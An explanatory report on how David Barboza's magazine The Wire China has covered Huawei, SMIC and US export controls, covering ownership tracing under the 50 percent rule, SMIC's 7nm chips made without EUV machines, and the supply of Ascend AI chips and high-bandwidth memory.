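# David Barboza and The Wire China on Huawei, SMIC and China's drive for chip self-sufficiency

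## Who are David Barboza and The Wire China, and how do they report on Chinese chips?

The Wire China is a weekly online magazine about Chinese business and its reach abroad. David Barboza, a former Shanghai bureau chief of The New York Times, co-founded it in 2020. Since then the magazine has followed China's effort to make its own advanced chips, largely through two companies. Huawei sells telecoms equipment and smartphones and designs many of the chips inside them. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) runs factories that make chips for Huawei and other customers. The United States restricts sales of its technology to both, and the Chinese state has funded domestic replacements, chiefly through an investment vehicle known as the Big Fund.

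### Barboza and the magazine

Barboza joined the Times in 1997 and covered the stock market, then business in the American Midwest. He moved to China as a business correspondent in 2004 and ran the Shanghai bureau from 2008 to 2015, according to *David Barboza*, his page on The Wire China's site. In 2013 he won the Pulitzer Prize for international reporting for exposing "billions in secret wealth owned by relatives of the prime minister", then Wen Jiabao. He was also on the team that won that year's prize for explanatory reporting, for its coverage of Apple's operations in China.

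Barboza's method in the Wen investigation is relevant to the chip coverage. Mathew Scott writes in *A Rare Gem*, a 2023 profile of the magazine, that Barboza relied heavily on Chinese corporate and public documents. This kind of reporting involves looking up a company's shareholders, then their shareholders, until the reporter reaches a person or a state body. Reporters elsewhere had long done this, but it was fairly new in China. China blocked the websites of the Times and Bloomberg after they published such stories.

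The magazine grew out of Barboza's complaint that journalists throw away the notes and documents behind their stories, which he makes in *A News Startup Focuses on Making a Business out of Reporting*, an essay for Nieman Reports. He wanted an archive that could be used in later investigations and eventually fund them. He left the Times in 2019 with backing from angel investors and a large part of his own savings. His co-founder, Lynn Zhang, had worked in private equity and specialised in corporate data. Their company runs the magazine and WireScreen, a database of Chinese companies and their owners. Businesses pay for WireScreen when they want to vet a partner or check that a sale complies with sanctions. According to Scott, the database soon became the "core of the company" and helps fund the magazine.

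Barboza seems to have published little about chips under his own name. His page on the magazine's site lists two interviews, one with the dissident Cai Xia and one with the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd, neither about semiconductors. He wrote about Huawei at the Times, but as a telecoms company. In *Scrutiny for Chinese Telecom Bid*, Barboza (2010) reported that eight Republican lawmakers had asked the Obama administration to examine Huawei's bid to supply equipment to the American carrier Sprint Nextel. Others wrote the magazine's chip stories, including Tim De Chant, Eliot Chen, Noah Berman and Rachel Cheung. Barboza influenced those stories as the founder who set up the newsroom and the database and chose the method.

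According to its "about" page, The Wire China publishes 45 issues a year, each with five or six pieces. Each issue leads with a cover story of about 3,000 words and also includes a news analysis, a long interview, opinion columns and "The Big Picture", a feature built from data and graphics. For example, the cover story of one January 2025 issue was an excerpt from Eva Dou's book *House of Huawei*. In the same issue, Berman examined the router maker TP-Link's ties to China in "The Big Picture" and interviewed a scholar of Chinese military strategy, while Cheung reported on what developing countries want from Chinese investors.

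Most of this is behind a paywall. Readers without a subscription see only the opening of an article and the summaries in a free letter sent on Sunday evenings, and these are the only sources for some of the chip stories discussed below. For example, the free part of The Wire China's 2020 cover story on SMIC describes executives striking a gong at the company's stock market debut in Shanghai, then breaks off mid-sentence about why that debut was different.

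The magazine asks its writers to do at least 25 interviews, ideally, before they write a cover story, and it discourages anonymous sources. It covers China mostly from outside, and Scott notes that it had no reporters in the country in 2023. This limits its reporting on subjects like SMIC's production lines. A writer in New York or Toronto can read company filings and talk to foreign suppliers, analysts and former officials, but cannot easily find out how many chips on a wafer work. The magazine should therefore be stronger on who owns and finances the Chinese chip industry than on what its factories can do.

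### How a chip is made, and who Huawei and SMIC are

Making a chip takes three steps, often carried out by different companies. A designer first lays out the circuit with specialised software. A factory then builds it on a wafer, a thin round slice of silicon. Another plant, or another part of the same company, cuts up the wafer, mounts each piece in a protective package with electrical connections, and tests it. American export rules follow the same division. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to a US chip rule that took effect in November 2026, distinguishes chip designers from "front-end fabricators" and from companies that do "outsourced assembly and test".

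A foundry is a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. The largest is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which pioneered the business of making chips only for others. This model lets a company such as Huawei sell advanced chips without owning a factory, but it leaves that company exposed if the foundry stops taking its orders.

The central process in the factory is lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. A machine shines light through a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Other machines then etch the pattern into the surface or add new material, and the cycle repeats layer by layer until the circuit is complete. The finished wafer holds many copies of the circuit, each of which is called a die once it is cut out.

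Some dies will have defects, and the share that work, called the yield, determines much of a chip's cost. Suppose a finished wafer costs $10,000 and carries 100 dies. At a yield of 80 percent, each working die costs $125. At 40 percent, it costs $250, and the factory makes half as many usable chips with the same machines. A country may therefore be able to make an advanced chip, but not cheaply or in quantity.

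The industry calls each generation of manufacturing technology a process node and gives it a name such as 7nm or 5nm (nm stands for nanometre, a billionth of a metre). A smaller number means that the factory packs transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, more densely. The numbers no longer refer to a physical dimension, as they once did. The magazine got this wrong in early 2021, when an explanatory note to one of its interviews gave the size of the transistors on the newest chips as five billionths of a metre. Neighbouring transistors on a 5nm chip are roughly ten times that distance apart.

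Eli Binder's interview for The Wire China with Dan Wang, then a technology analyst at the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, is still a good guide to where China stood at that time. Wang thought Chinese companies were relatively good at designing chips, which he called simpler than manufacturing them. Manufacturing requires billions of dollars of equipment, as well as know-how that Chinese firms had not managed to build up, and he put SMIC about five years behind TSMC. He thought China was furthest behind in the machines that make chips and the software used to design them. American firms dominated the market for the machines and supplied almost all of the software.

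Huawei designs chips through its subsidiary HiSilicon, and SMIC manufactures chips. SMIC, which Fortune (2020) describes as Beijing's answer to TSMC, was founded in 2000 and is mainland China's largest foundry, with revenue of $3 billion in 2019. The two companies' most visible collaboration was Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone of 2023. HiSilicon designed the phone's main processor and SMIC made it, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank.

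American suspicion of Huawei is much older than the chip dispute. Dou's excerpt, "Huawei's 'Iron Army'", describes how the company set up business in Iraq before the fall of Saddam Hussein and so first came to be seen as a threat to US security. The Wire China noted in the free letter introducing the excerpt that the first calls to restrict American technology sales to Huawei came in 2001. Washington did not fully act on them until 2019.

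It did so with the Entity List, which the US Commerce Department maintains. Companies need a licence to sell controlled American technology to organisations on the list, which Huawei joined in May 2019 and SMIC in December 2020. In an investigation into how TSMC-made chips may have ended up with Huawei, The Wire China (2024) explained that the restriction applies to companies anywhere whose products contain American technology, as nearly all advanced chips do.

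### Ownership records and the 50 percent rule

The list's obvious weakness is that it covers only the companies it names, and a large company can create new ones faster than officials can add them. In 2025 the Trump administration drafted a "50 percent rule" to fix this by automatically extending the restrictions to any company in which listed organisations held a majority. In "The 50 Percent Problem", a data feature published by The Wire China on 13 July 2025, Eliot Chen examined how widely the draft rule would apply.

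Chen used WireScreen's records to trace the corporate structures of Huawei and SMIC, and found that together they had more than 130 majority-owned subsidiaries that the rule could apply to. That figure appears to exclude subsidiaries already named on the list, since Chen says Huawei alone has more than 140 of those.

The search found a more striking gap at SMIC. The Commerce Department had listed SMIC and 10 subsidiaries in 2020, citing their alleged part in "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces, and it added two more subsidiaries in 2024. Yet several of SMIC's largest subsidiaries by registered capital, the sum that shareholders commit to a company, were not on the list. Two of them, with $10.5 billion between them, were founded after SMIC was listed, and a third, with $5 billion, was founded just days before. The omissions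 show how much of the group a list of names can miss, but they don't prove that SMIC set up the companies to escape the controls, because a growing chipmaker would need new subsidiaries anyway.

The same records turned up companies that few people would consider security threats. SMIC wholly owns two private schools, in Beijing and Shanghai, which it founded in 2001 for its employees' children. They now take other pupils and teach American Advanced Placement courses, and the Beijing school employs about 50 expatriate staff. Chen pointed out that the rule could bring both schools under export controls and perhaps restrict the Americans who work there. Matthew Axelrod, a former head of export enforcement at Commerce, objected more generally that the danger may lie in goods going to one division of a company and not another, while a rule based on ownership does not distinguish between divisions.

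Chen's hardest case was UNIC Capital, an investment firm that helps finance Chinese chipmaking. SMIC owned 49.5 percent of it, just short of the threshold. The other major shareholder was Tsinghua Unigroup, a Chinese chip group. Wise Road Capital, which Commerce had put on the Entity List in December 2024, owned 12.6 percent of Unigroup. That gave Wise Road an indirect stake of about 6.2 percent in UNIC (the figures imply that Unigroup held roughly 49 percent), which brings the total to 55.7 percent when added to SMIC's share. Whether UNIC crossed the threshold therefore depended on how Commerce counted indirect stakes.

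Commerce published the rule on 29 September 2025, and it took effect the next day. Bloomberg Government's *US Hits Sanctioned Firms' Subsidiaries, Drawing Chinese Rebuke* (2025) named Huawei as an example of the companies that Commerce wanted to stop from buying through affiliates. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2025), the licence requirement now applied to any foreign company in which "one or more" listed entities held 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly. Until then Commerce had generally treated an unlisted subsidiary as legally distinct from its listed parent and had not applied the requirement to it. The words "one or more" mean that the stakes of separate listed owners are added together. They do not by themselves settle whether a minority holding like Wise Road's counts when it runs through an intermediate company, so UNIC's position remained uncertain.

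The rule shifted work from the government to exporters, who would have to trace their customers' owners. Thea Kendler, a former Commerce official whom Chen interviewed, doubted that industry was ready for it. In October 2025 WireScreen (2025) announced that it had identified more than 20,000 Chinese entities under the rule, against roughly 1,300 China-related names on the list itself. WireScreen belongs to the same company as the magazine and sells the data that exporters would need, so a large number served its business. That matters when reading the magazine's work on the subject, though the feature discloses the link and much of what Chen reports about particular firms can be checked against company records. Those records don't show control without ownership. If a listed company directs a firm through a 40 percent stake or a friendly shareholder, neither the database count nor the rule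 covers that firm.

The rule was in force for less than six weeks. Commerce suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce to 10 January 2027, which ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reported as a way to allow more time for talks on a broader deal. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs the Entity List, then extended the rule's suspension to the same date (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). The bureau plans to consider public comments on the rule in later rulemaking, so the text could still change. As of early December 2026, the list again covers only the entities it names, so a subsidiary like the three that Chen found at SMIC is not covered unless Commerce adds it individually.

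## How did SMIC make a 7nm chip for the Mate 60 Pro without EUV machines?

SMIC used deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, an older type that it could still buy, and printed the finest layers of the chip in several passes instead of one. TSMC had already used this technique to mass-produce 7nm chips without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines by 2018. Even so, the Mate 60 Pro surprised many people in Washington when Huawei launched it in August 2023. It would also have surprised anyone who relied on The Wire China's main article on the subject, in which analysts thought SMIC's only sensible course was to set advanced chips aside for now.

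### The machine that SMIC never received

The Wire China published its cover story "The SMIC Smackdown" on 20 December 2020, two days after the United States put SMIC on the Entity List. In the introduction, the magazine asked whether "China's best hope for homegrown semiconductors" would crack under the new sanctions. Seven weeks later, De Chant (2021) addressed the same question in *The Chip Choke Point* by focusing on an EUV lithography machine that SMIC had ordered in 2018. The machine was priced at $120 million and came from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of such machines.

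A former senior official told De Chant that Washington began lobbying the Dutch government almost as soon as SMIC placed the order. Some months later, in a previously unreported request, American officials also sought assurances from Japan that it would not sell next-generation lithography equipment to Chinese companies. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo pressed the Dutch on a visit to The Hague in June 2019. A few weeks later, Dutch prime minister Mark Rutte visited Washington, where the deputy national security adviser gave him an intelligence report on what would happen if China acquired ASML's technology. In November 2019, news leaked that the Dutch government had not renewed ASML's export licence, and SMIC never received the machine.

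James Andrew Lewis, a technology specialist at CSIS, told De Chant that the Dutch would have approved the sale if left to themselves. That may be too simple, because CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* cites a Dutch government document showing that the defence ministry strongly supported limits on EUV exports to China at the time.

EUV machines are valuable because they print with much shorter wavelengths of light, 13.5nm against 193nm for the best DUV machines. That light is hard to produce. The machine drops near-microscopic beads of molten tin into a vacuum chamber, where cameras track each bead and a laser hits it twice. The first pulse flattens the bead, and the second vaporises it into a plasma that emits EUV light. This happens 50,000 times a second. Air absorbs EUV light and no lens is transparent enough to focus it, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers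 the light to the wafer with 11 mirrors, one of which carries the circuit pattern. Each mirror has more than 100 extremely thin layers of silicon and molybdenum, polished to a precision measured in atoms.

### SMIC's choices in 2021

De Chant's sources thought SMIC had little chance of copying an EUV machine. The machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML buys from about 5,000 suppliers, many of which are the only maker of their part. Chinese companies had yet to produce even an advanced DUV machine. A working copy would not have been enough either, because Samsung and TSMC had needed years of trial and error before they could use EUV in production.

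SMIC was about four generations behind the leaders, so it might have tried to skip a generation. De Chant reported that this almost never works, because problems left unsolved at one node can get worse at the next. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School explained that foundries raise yields through many small experiments and rarely through one big leap.

In March 2020, SMIC said it would get more out of its existing machines and promised to mass-produce chips equivalent to TSMC's previous generation by the end of that year, without EUV. Paul Triolo, then at the consultancy Eurasia Group, expected the company to "pull out all the stops" but doubted that it could reach commercial yields. SMIC would need several masks where EUV needs one. Each would add time and expense, and all of them would have to line up. De Chant wrote that if cost were no object, SMIC might repeat the process until it had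 a handful of working chips, but even then it would only reach where TSMC had been a couple of years earlier. Analysts told De Chant that SMIC's only sensible option was to make mature chips, which were in high demand.

### How multiple patterning works

A standard formula in optics, the Rayleigh criterion, gives the finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

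The pitch is the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines, and the half-pitch is half of that. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k₁ depends on the factory's process and cannot fall below 0.25. The best DUV machines hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. With 193nm light, their smallest possible half-pitch is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36nm, which means a pitch of about 71nm. In practice factories manage a little under 80nm. The finest wires on a 7nm chip need a pitch of around 40nm, about half of what a single exposure can print.

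One solution is to divide the lines between two masks. The factory prints every other line with the first mask and etches those lines into a protective layer on top of the wafer. It then applies a fresh light-sensitive coating, prints the missing lines with the second mask, and etches them into the same layer, before transferring the combined pattern to the material below. If the second mask is slightly off to one side, some gaps come out too narrow and others too wide, and neighbouring wires may touch. The masks have to line up to within a few nanometres. De Chant wrote that a misalignment of one micron could ruin a wafer, which greatly understates the difficulty, because a micron is 1,000nm, or 25 times the pitch of the finest wires.

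Factories can avoid much of this risk by using the thickness of a thin film to set the spacing. They print a row of temporary lines at a pitch that DUV can handle and cover them with an even coating. They etch the coating off the flat surfaces, leaving it only on the sides of each line, and then remove the temporary lines. This leaves two thin walls for each original line, doubling the number of lines without a second mask. Repeating the process gives four times the original number. Because it produces only long parallel lines, the factory still needs extra masks to cut them into a circuit, and it has to align those masks precisely.

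All of this takes machine time, and each added step can introduce a defect. In CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip*, Matthew Schleich and William Reinsch estimate that SMIC might use a DUV machine three or four times to get a 7nm result. They presumably mean three or four times for each of the finest layers, since the whole chip needs more than 60 rounds of lithography, according to Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, an analysis for the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis.

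Patel and colleagues estimated that making 5nm chips without EUV would raise the cost of lithography by 55 to 60 percent. Lithography accounts for only about 30 percent of the cost of processing a 5nm wafer, so the total would rise by about a fifth, not counting any loss of yield.

### What the teardown found

Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023, while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, soon obtained one. Its engineers measured the main processor, the Kirin 9000s, at 107 square millimetres and identified SMIC as the maker from features on the die. They then measured the spacing of the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring. The dimensions were smaller than those of SMIC's 14nm process but larger than those of 5nm chips, and the team concluded that SMIC had used N+2, its second-generation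 7nm process. This was a step back for Huawei, because TSMC had made the earlier Kirin 9000 at 5nm before the sanctions cut off supply.

SMIC had already sold a 7nm chip for mining bitcoin. CSIS dates that chip to July 2022 at the latest and possibly to July 2021, five months after De Chant's article. Mining chips are easier to make than phone processors because they lack dense blocks of memory, so SMIC could practise on them. SMIC had also been developing N+2 since at least early 2020, so the course that De Chant's analysts thought unwise was already well under way when they spoke.

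They were right that multiple patterning costs more and lowers yields, but wrong to judge SMIC as an ordinary business. In *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, an analysis for TechInsights, Dick James pointed out that TSMC and Intel had both made 7nm chips without EUV, and that China could "ignore the profit motive" if it wanted such chips for security reasons. CSIS calculated that if SMIC processed 35,000 wafers a month and charged $10,000 for each, buying all its 7nm output would cost $4.2 billion a year. China had already spent more than $100 billion supporting its chip industry.

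### The argument over export controls

The Wire China published two articles on the phone that autumn. *What Huawei's New Phone Means for U.S. Efforts to Crimp China* described the phone as a "headache" for American officials and a reason to question the export controls. *What Huawei's New Mate 60 Means for China* (2023), dated 1 October, called for a "nuanced debate" about how well US trade policy had worked. Non-subscribers can read little more than that in either article, and the detailed public arguments came from other sources.

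Patel and colleagues thought the controls had plainly failed. In October 2022 the Biden administration had restricted sales to China of equipment for making advanced chips, which for processors meant 16nm or below. Yet SMIC could still import ASML's NXT:1980i, the DUV machine TSMC had used to make more than 100,000 7nm wafers a month. Most of the other equipment for 7nm also works at 28nm, and the three analysts alleged that SMIC bought it for 28nm production and then used it for advanced chips. People in the industry gave CSIS conflicting accounts of this. One called the illegal diversion of materials and spare parts "rampant", while others said the rumours about complete machines were false.

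To estimate how much SMIC could make, Patel and colleagues began with reports that its first 7nm factory would have 15 advanced DUV machines. They assumed that each machine could expose 165 wafers an hour, half of ASML's figure, and that each wafer needed 60 exposures. Running day and night for 30 days, one machine would make 118,800 exposures, enough for 1,980 finished wafers. Fifteen machines would give about 30,000 wafers a month. The estimate leaves no time for maintenance or breakdowns, and the number of machines was hearsay.

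Estimates of yield varied even more. Patel and colleagues had heard from sources in China that SMIC had about 0.14 defects per square centimetre. In the simplest model, yield equals e^(−A×D), where A is the die area and D is the defect density. A die of 1.07 square centimetres would then have a yield of 86 percent, although some of those chips might still be too slow or use too much power. Industry sources told CSIS that the yield was roughly 50 percent, which implies more than four times as many defects. Schleich and Reinsch thought it could be as low as 15 percent. They concluded that the controls were limiting China, and that 7nm production with DUV would probably be unprofitable and unsustainable. Raimondo said on 19 September that the United States had "no evidence" that China could make 7nm chips at scale.

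Raimondo's statement was hard to test because "at scale" is vague, but CSIS's figures allow a rough check. One of its sources said that SMIC could process 35,000 advanced wafers a month and was using about a third of that capacity for 7nm. With 550 Huawei chips on a wafer and a yield of 50 percent, that comes to about 38 million chips a year, which is more than a demonstration but far short of the 240 million phones Huawei sold in 2019. Huawei expected to sell around 20 million phones with the new chips in 2023, which SMIC could supply, and as many as 60 million in 2024, for which SMIC would need to expand.

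CSIS took a middle position, arguing that the phone showed the controls had not achieved all their aims but did not prove them useless. Much of the problem was how officials had written the rules. When Commerce listed SMIC in 2020, it said it would normally refuse licences only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm or below. Hardly any equipment met that description, because factories can also use almost all of it to make 14nm chips. Between November 2020 and April 2021, Commerce approved 188 licences for SMIC's suppliers, worth nearly $42 billion. Even after the US tightened its rules in October 2022, SMIC could still buy from abroad, because Japan's restrictions took effect only in July 2023 and the Netherlands' in September.

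Berman and Chen showed how this delay came about in The Wire China's *Walling off China* (2025), a cover story based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, many of whom spoke anonymously to discuss internal deliberations or because they feared reprisals from the Trump administration. The article helps explain why the controls left SMIC so much room, though it does not discuss the Mate 60 Pro. President Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, but talks with Japan and the Netherlands were going slowly. Officials wanted to act while China's chipmaking was still constrained, so they went ahead alone in October. Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export controls at Commerce, described this as a "down payment" to show allies that Washington was serious. By the end of January 2023, Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to follow, though their rules remained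 looser than the American ones.

A person who knew of American equipment makers' talks with the government told The Wire China that the companies had cooperated just enough to persuade officials that narrowly targeted rules would work, and so kept much of their business in China. This person thought officials may have been wrong to accept that argument. Biden had also told his staff to "use a scalpel". Narrow rules suited companies and allies, but they let SMIC buy most of what it needed for 7nm.

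When a congressional committee chairman asked Estevez whether SMIC had broken American law by making the chip for Huawei, he replied "potentially", the South China Morning Post reported. By December 2024, Raimondo was calling the attempt to hold China back "a fool's errand", in a remark The Wire China quotes.

### The Kirin chips since 2023

In April 2024, TechInsights found a newer processor than the Mate 60 Pro's, the Kirin 9010, in Huawei's Pura 70 phone, according to Fortune (2024). The Kirin 9020 followed in the Mate 70 later that year. SMIC made both at 7nm. Huawei had shown that it could keep supplying advanced chips, though some experts had expected the Mate 60 Pro to be a one-off. It had not yet shown that SMIC could move to a finer process.

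SMIC took that step with N+3, the process behind the Kirin 9030 of late 2025. Luke James (2026), in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* for Tom's Hardware, reported that a SemiAnalysis teardown found wires at a pitch of 32.5nm. Doubling a DUV machine's lines once can reach only 36nm, even at the theoretical limit, so SMIC must have divided the pattern further. The wires were closer together than on Intel's newest process, 18A, but SMIC fit 38 percent fewer transistors into the same area. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, classed the process as 7nm and reported that the chip remained much less efficient than its foreign rivals.

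In 2023, Schleich and Reinsch wrote that the lack of EUV put a "hard stop" on going below 7nm, while Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected a true 5nm chip in 2025 or 2026. SemiAnalysis said a 5nm process without EUV could fit more than 130 million transistors into a square millimetre. He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's chip business, gives a figure of about 155 million for the Kirin 9030 Pro. By that figure, SemiAnalysis was right, but the figure comes from Huawei, and companies count transistors in different ways. Progress has clearly continued past 7nm, although analysts disagree about whether to call the result 5nm.

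Huawei's newest processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, gains density by stacking two dies face to face and bonding them with copper connections. It went on show in October 2026. In *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, Bùi describes how the technology channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice one open. The upper die does most of the computing and appears to use SMIC's N+3 process. The lower die, apparently made on the older N+2, holds memory and connections to the rest of the phone. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes. Stacking shortens the distance signals travel between the processor and its memory, which should let the chip run at the same speed on a lower voltage.

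Huawei says this raised density by 55 percent without a new process node (Li, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*) and cut the power used by the main processor cores by 41 percent. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), each of the two dies measures about 121 square millimetres, almost the same as the single die of the earlier Kirin 9030S. The higher density therefore means more transistors in the same space in the phone, but the chip uses nearly twice as much silicon. The investment research firm Bernstein still judged the chip an important advance and estimated that it cut Huawei's lag behind Apple from about four years to three.

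Stacking also makes production harder, because both dies must work and the bond between them must hold. An analyst quoted by 凤凰网 suspected that the yield of finished chips was still low, since Huawei had reserved them for its most expensive phones. The Mate 90 Pro Max has the new processor and costs 9,499 yuan, according to *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. The cheaper Mate 90 and Mate 90 Pro use the Kirin 9030 and 9035.

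## Who makes Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and how many can it get?

Huawei sells its processors for training and running AI models under the name Ascend. Both SMIC and TSMC have made them, even though TSMC says it stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. TSMC's role became public on 9 October 2024, when TechInsights released an analysis of an Ascend 910B that concluded TSMC had made the main die. Earlier reports had named SMIC as the die's maker, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm suspected acting as a Huawei*.

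*TSMC's Huawei Headache* (2024), by Eliot Chen and Noah Berman of The Wire China, examines how TSMC's chips could have reached Huawei. They noted that TSMC supplies only about 500 companies worldwide, so there were few possible intermediaries. Suspicion had already fallen on Sophgo, a chip designer in Xiamen, China. Sources told Reuters that Sophgo had ordered chips matching the one in the Huawei processor, Taipei Times (2024) reported. TSMC informed the Taiwanese and US governments and stopped shipping to Sophgo.

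Chen and Berman went through Sophgo's ownership records and found ties to both the cryptocurrency business and the Chinese state, according to a summary in the magazine's free letter, The Wire China's *Close Connections* (2024). The crypto tie was Zhan Ketuan (also called Micree Zhan), who founded Sophgo in 2019 and had earlier co-founded Bitmain. Bitmain makes about four-fifths of the world's specialised bitcoin mining machines and has long bought its chips from TSMC. This connection might explain how Sophgo, a little-known designer, became a TSMC customer, but shared ownership doesn't prove that Bitmain helped Sophgo place an order, and Bitmain denies any involvement.

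In a statement of 27 October 2024 quoted by Asia Times, Sophgo said it had "never engaged in any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei" and had sent TSMC a detailed report to prove this. Huawei also denied doing business with Sophgo. Washington still told TSMC in November to halt shipments of AI chips to China, according to *US to TSMC* (Nusca, 2024), and it put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. Taiwan already had its own export controls, intended to stop China from making advanced chips.

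Berman followed up in July 2025 with *Bitmain's Trump Card* in The Wire China. According to WireScreen, Zhan held a 22.6 percent stake in Sophgo, the largest of any individual. His brother-in-law Zhou Feng, a senior Bitmain executive, had held supervisory posts at Sophgo subsidiaries until January and February 2025, around the time of the blacklisting. Bitmain and Sophgo still leased adjacent floors of a Beijing office building. A Bitmain representative told Berman that the companies had "no equity relationship or business overlap" and that Zhou had only been an adviser.

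Bitmain was meanwhile expanding in the United States, where a mining company co-founded by Eric Trump planned to buy up to $320 million of its equipment. Washington had not restricted Bitmain's chip supply. But by October 2025, TSMC's orders from Sophgo had fallen to zero and those from Bitmain had halved, according to supply-chain sources cited in Chen's (2025) *Weekly news roundup* for DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication. The next month, Bloomberg (2025) reported that Bitmain had been the focus of a US national security investigation.

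### How much of Huawei's output came from TSMC

The dies from TSMC make it hard to judge SMIC by Huawei's Ascend shipments. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis study by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (September 2025), put shipments at 507,000 in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and forecast 805,000 for 2025, including 653,000 of the newer 910C. It estimated that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls.

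A 910B needs one of these dies and a 910C needs two, so the Ascends of 2024 and 2025 required at most 2.2 million dies, or about 2.8 million if a fifth were lost in packaging. TSMC's dies alone could therefore have covered both years' output. SMIC also made Ascend dies, but the shipment figures don't show how many.

TechInsights later also found TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C, along with memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The samples were too few to show what share of all 910Cs had foreign parts. Patel and colleagues suspected that Huawei was still using shell companies to get other chips from TSMC, including network switches and server processors.

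### Why an AI chip is harder to make than a phone chip

AI processors use much larger dies, and a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. The table below applies the yield formula from the Mate 60 Pro estimates, Y = e^(−A×D), with an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre for every chip. The areas of the Ascend dies come from a 2026 study of Huawei's chip plans by Epoch AI, a research institute. The number of dies on a 300mm wafer is a standard approximation that ignores the gaps left for cutting, so the last two columns are slightly high.

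| Processor | Area of each die | Yield | Working dies per wafer | Processors per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9000s (one die) | 1.07 cm² | 81% | 480 | 480 |
| Ascend 910C (two dies) | 6.65 cm² | 26% | 21 | 10 |
| Ascend 950 (two dies) | 4.0 cm² | 45% | 64 | 32 |

A wafer that could supply 480 phones thus produces about ten 910Cs. This result depends heavily on the defect rate. If only half of the phone dies worked, as CSIS's industry sources said in 2023, just over 1 percent of the 910C's dies would work by the same formula. Real yields can be higher than the formula's result, because designers can switch off a faulty part of an AI chip and sell the rest.

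Huawei's newest Ascend, the 950, has much smaller dies than the 910C. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason, since Huawei expected to rely far more on SMIC for this chip. The smaller dies made the 950 less powerful. Epoch AI measures chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a processor that began shipping in 2022. It counts a 950 as half an H100, while its totals imply about 0.8 for a 910C. The 950 makes up some of the difference by handling 8-bit numbers directly, which the 910C cannot do. Many AI models can use 8-bit numbers in place of 16-bit ones.

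SMIC could probably make enough dies if it gave Ascend priority. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated that its capacity for chips at 7nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. They wrote that at most 20,000 of these would produce "millions" of Ascend dies a month. That is too high for dies the size of the 910C's, because 20,000 wafers hold only about 1.6 million, including defective ones. At the yield in the table, those wafers would give around 5 million working dies a year, enough for 2.5 million 910Cs. This is still several times what Huawei was shipping, so the conclusion that SMIC would soon stop being the main obstacle holds up. SMIC had been giving Ascend only a small share of its capacity because phone chips were better business.

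### The shortage of memory

An AI processor also needs a constant supply of data, and ordinary memory is too slow for many of its tasks. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is faster because its memory dies are stacked and placed right beside the processor, with thousands of connections between the stack and the processor. Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron make most HBM. The main Chinese producer, CXMT, is just beginning to make it in quantity.

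Huawei relied on foreign HBM in 2025. Washington announced restrictions on HBM sales to China on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimated that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks between those dates, and that China had acquired 13 million stacks in all. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. They expected the stock to run out around the end of 2025 and Ascend production to fall in 2026, when CXMT would make about 2 million stacks, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. According to the same study, Beijing asked Washington in trade talks in 2025 to relax its controls on HBM, but did not ask it to relax those on lithography machines or access to TSMC.

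Epoch AI instead expects output to rise, from 800,000 Ascends in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026. It arrived at this figure by estimating how much memory Huawei could get from each source and which chips that memory would fit:

| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
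| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of the total therefore consists of chips without true HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory unsuitable for the leading language models. Huawei found a use for it by splitting the work of running a model between two chips. The 950PR processes the user's prompt, which requires a lot of calculation but moves relatively little data. The 950DT has 2.5 times the memory bandwidth, so it is better suited to generating the answer, which requires repeatedly reading the model from memory.

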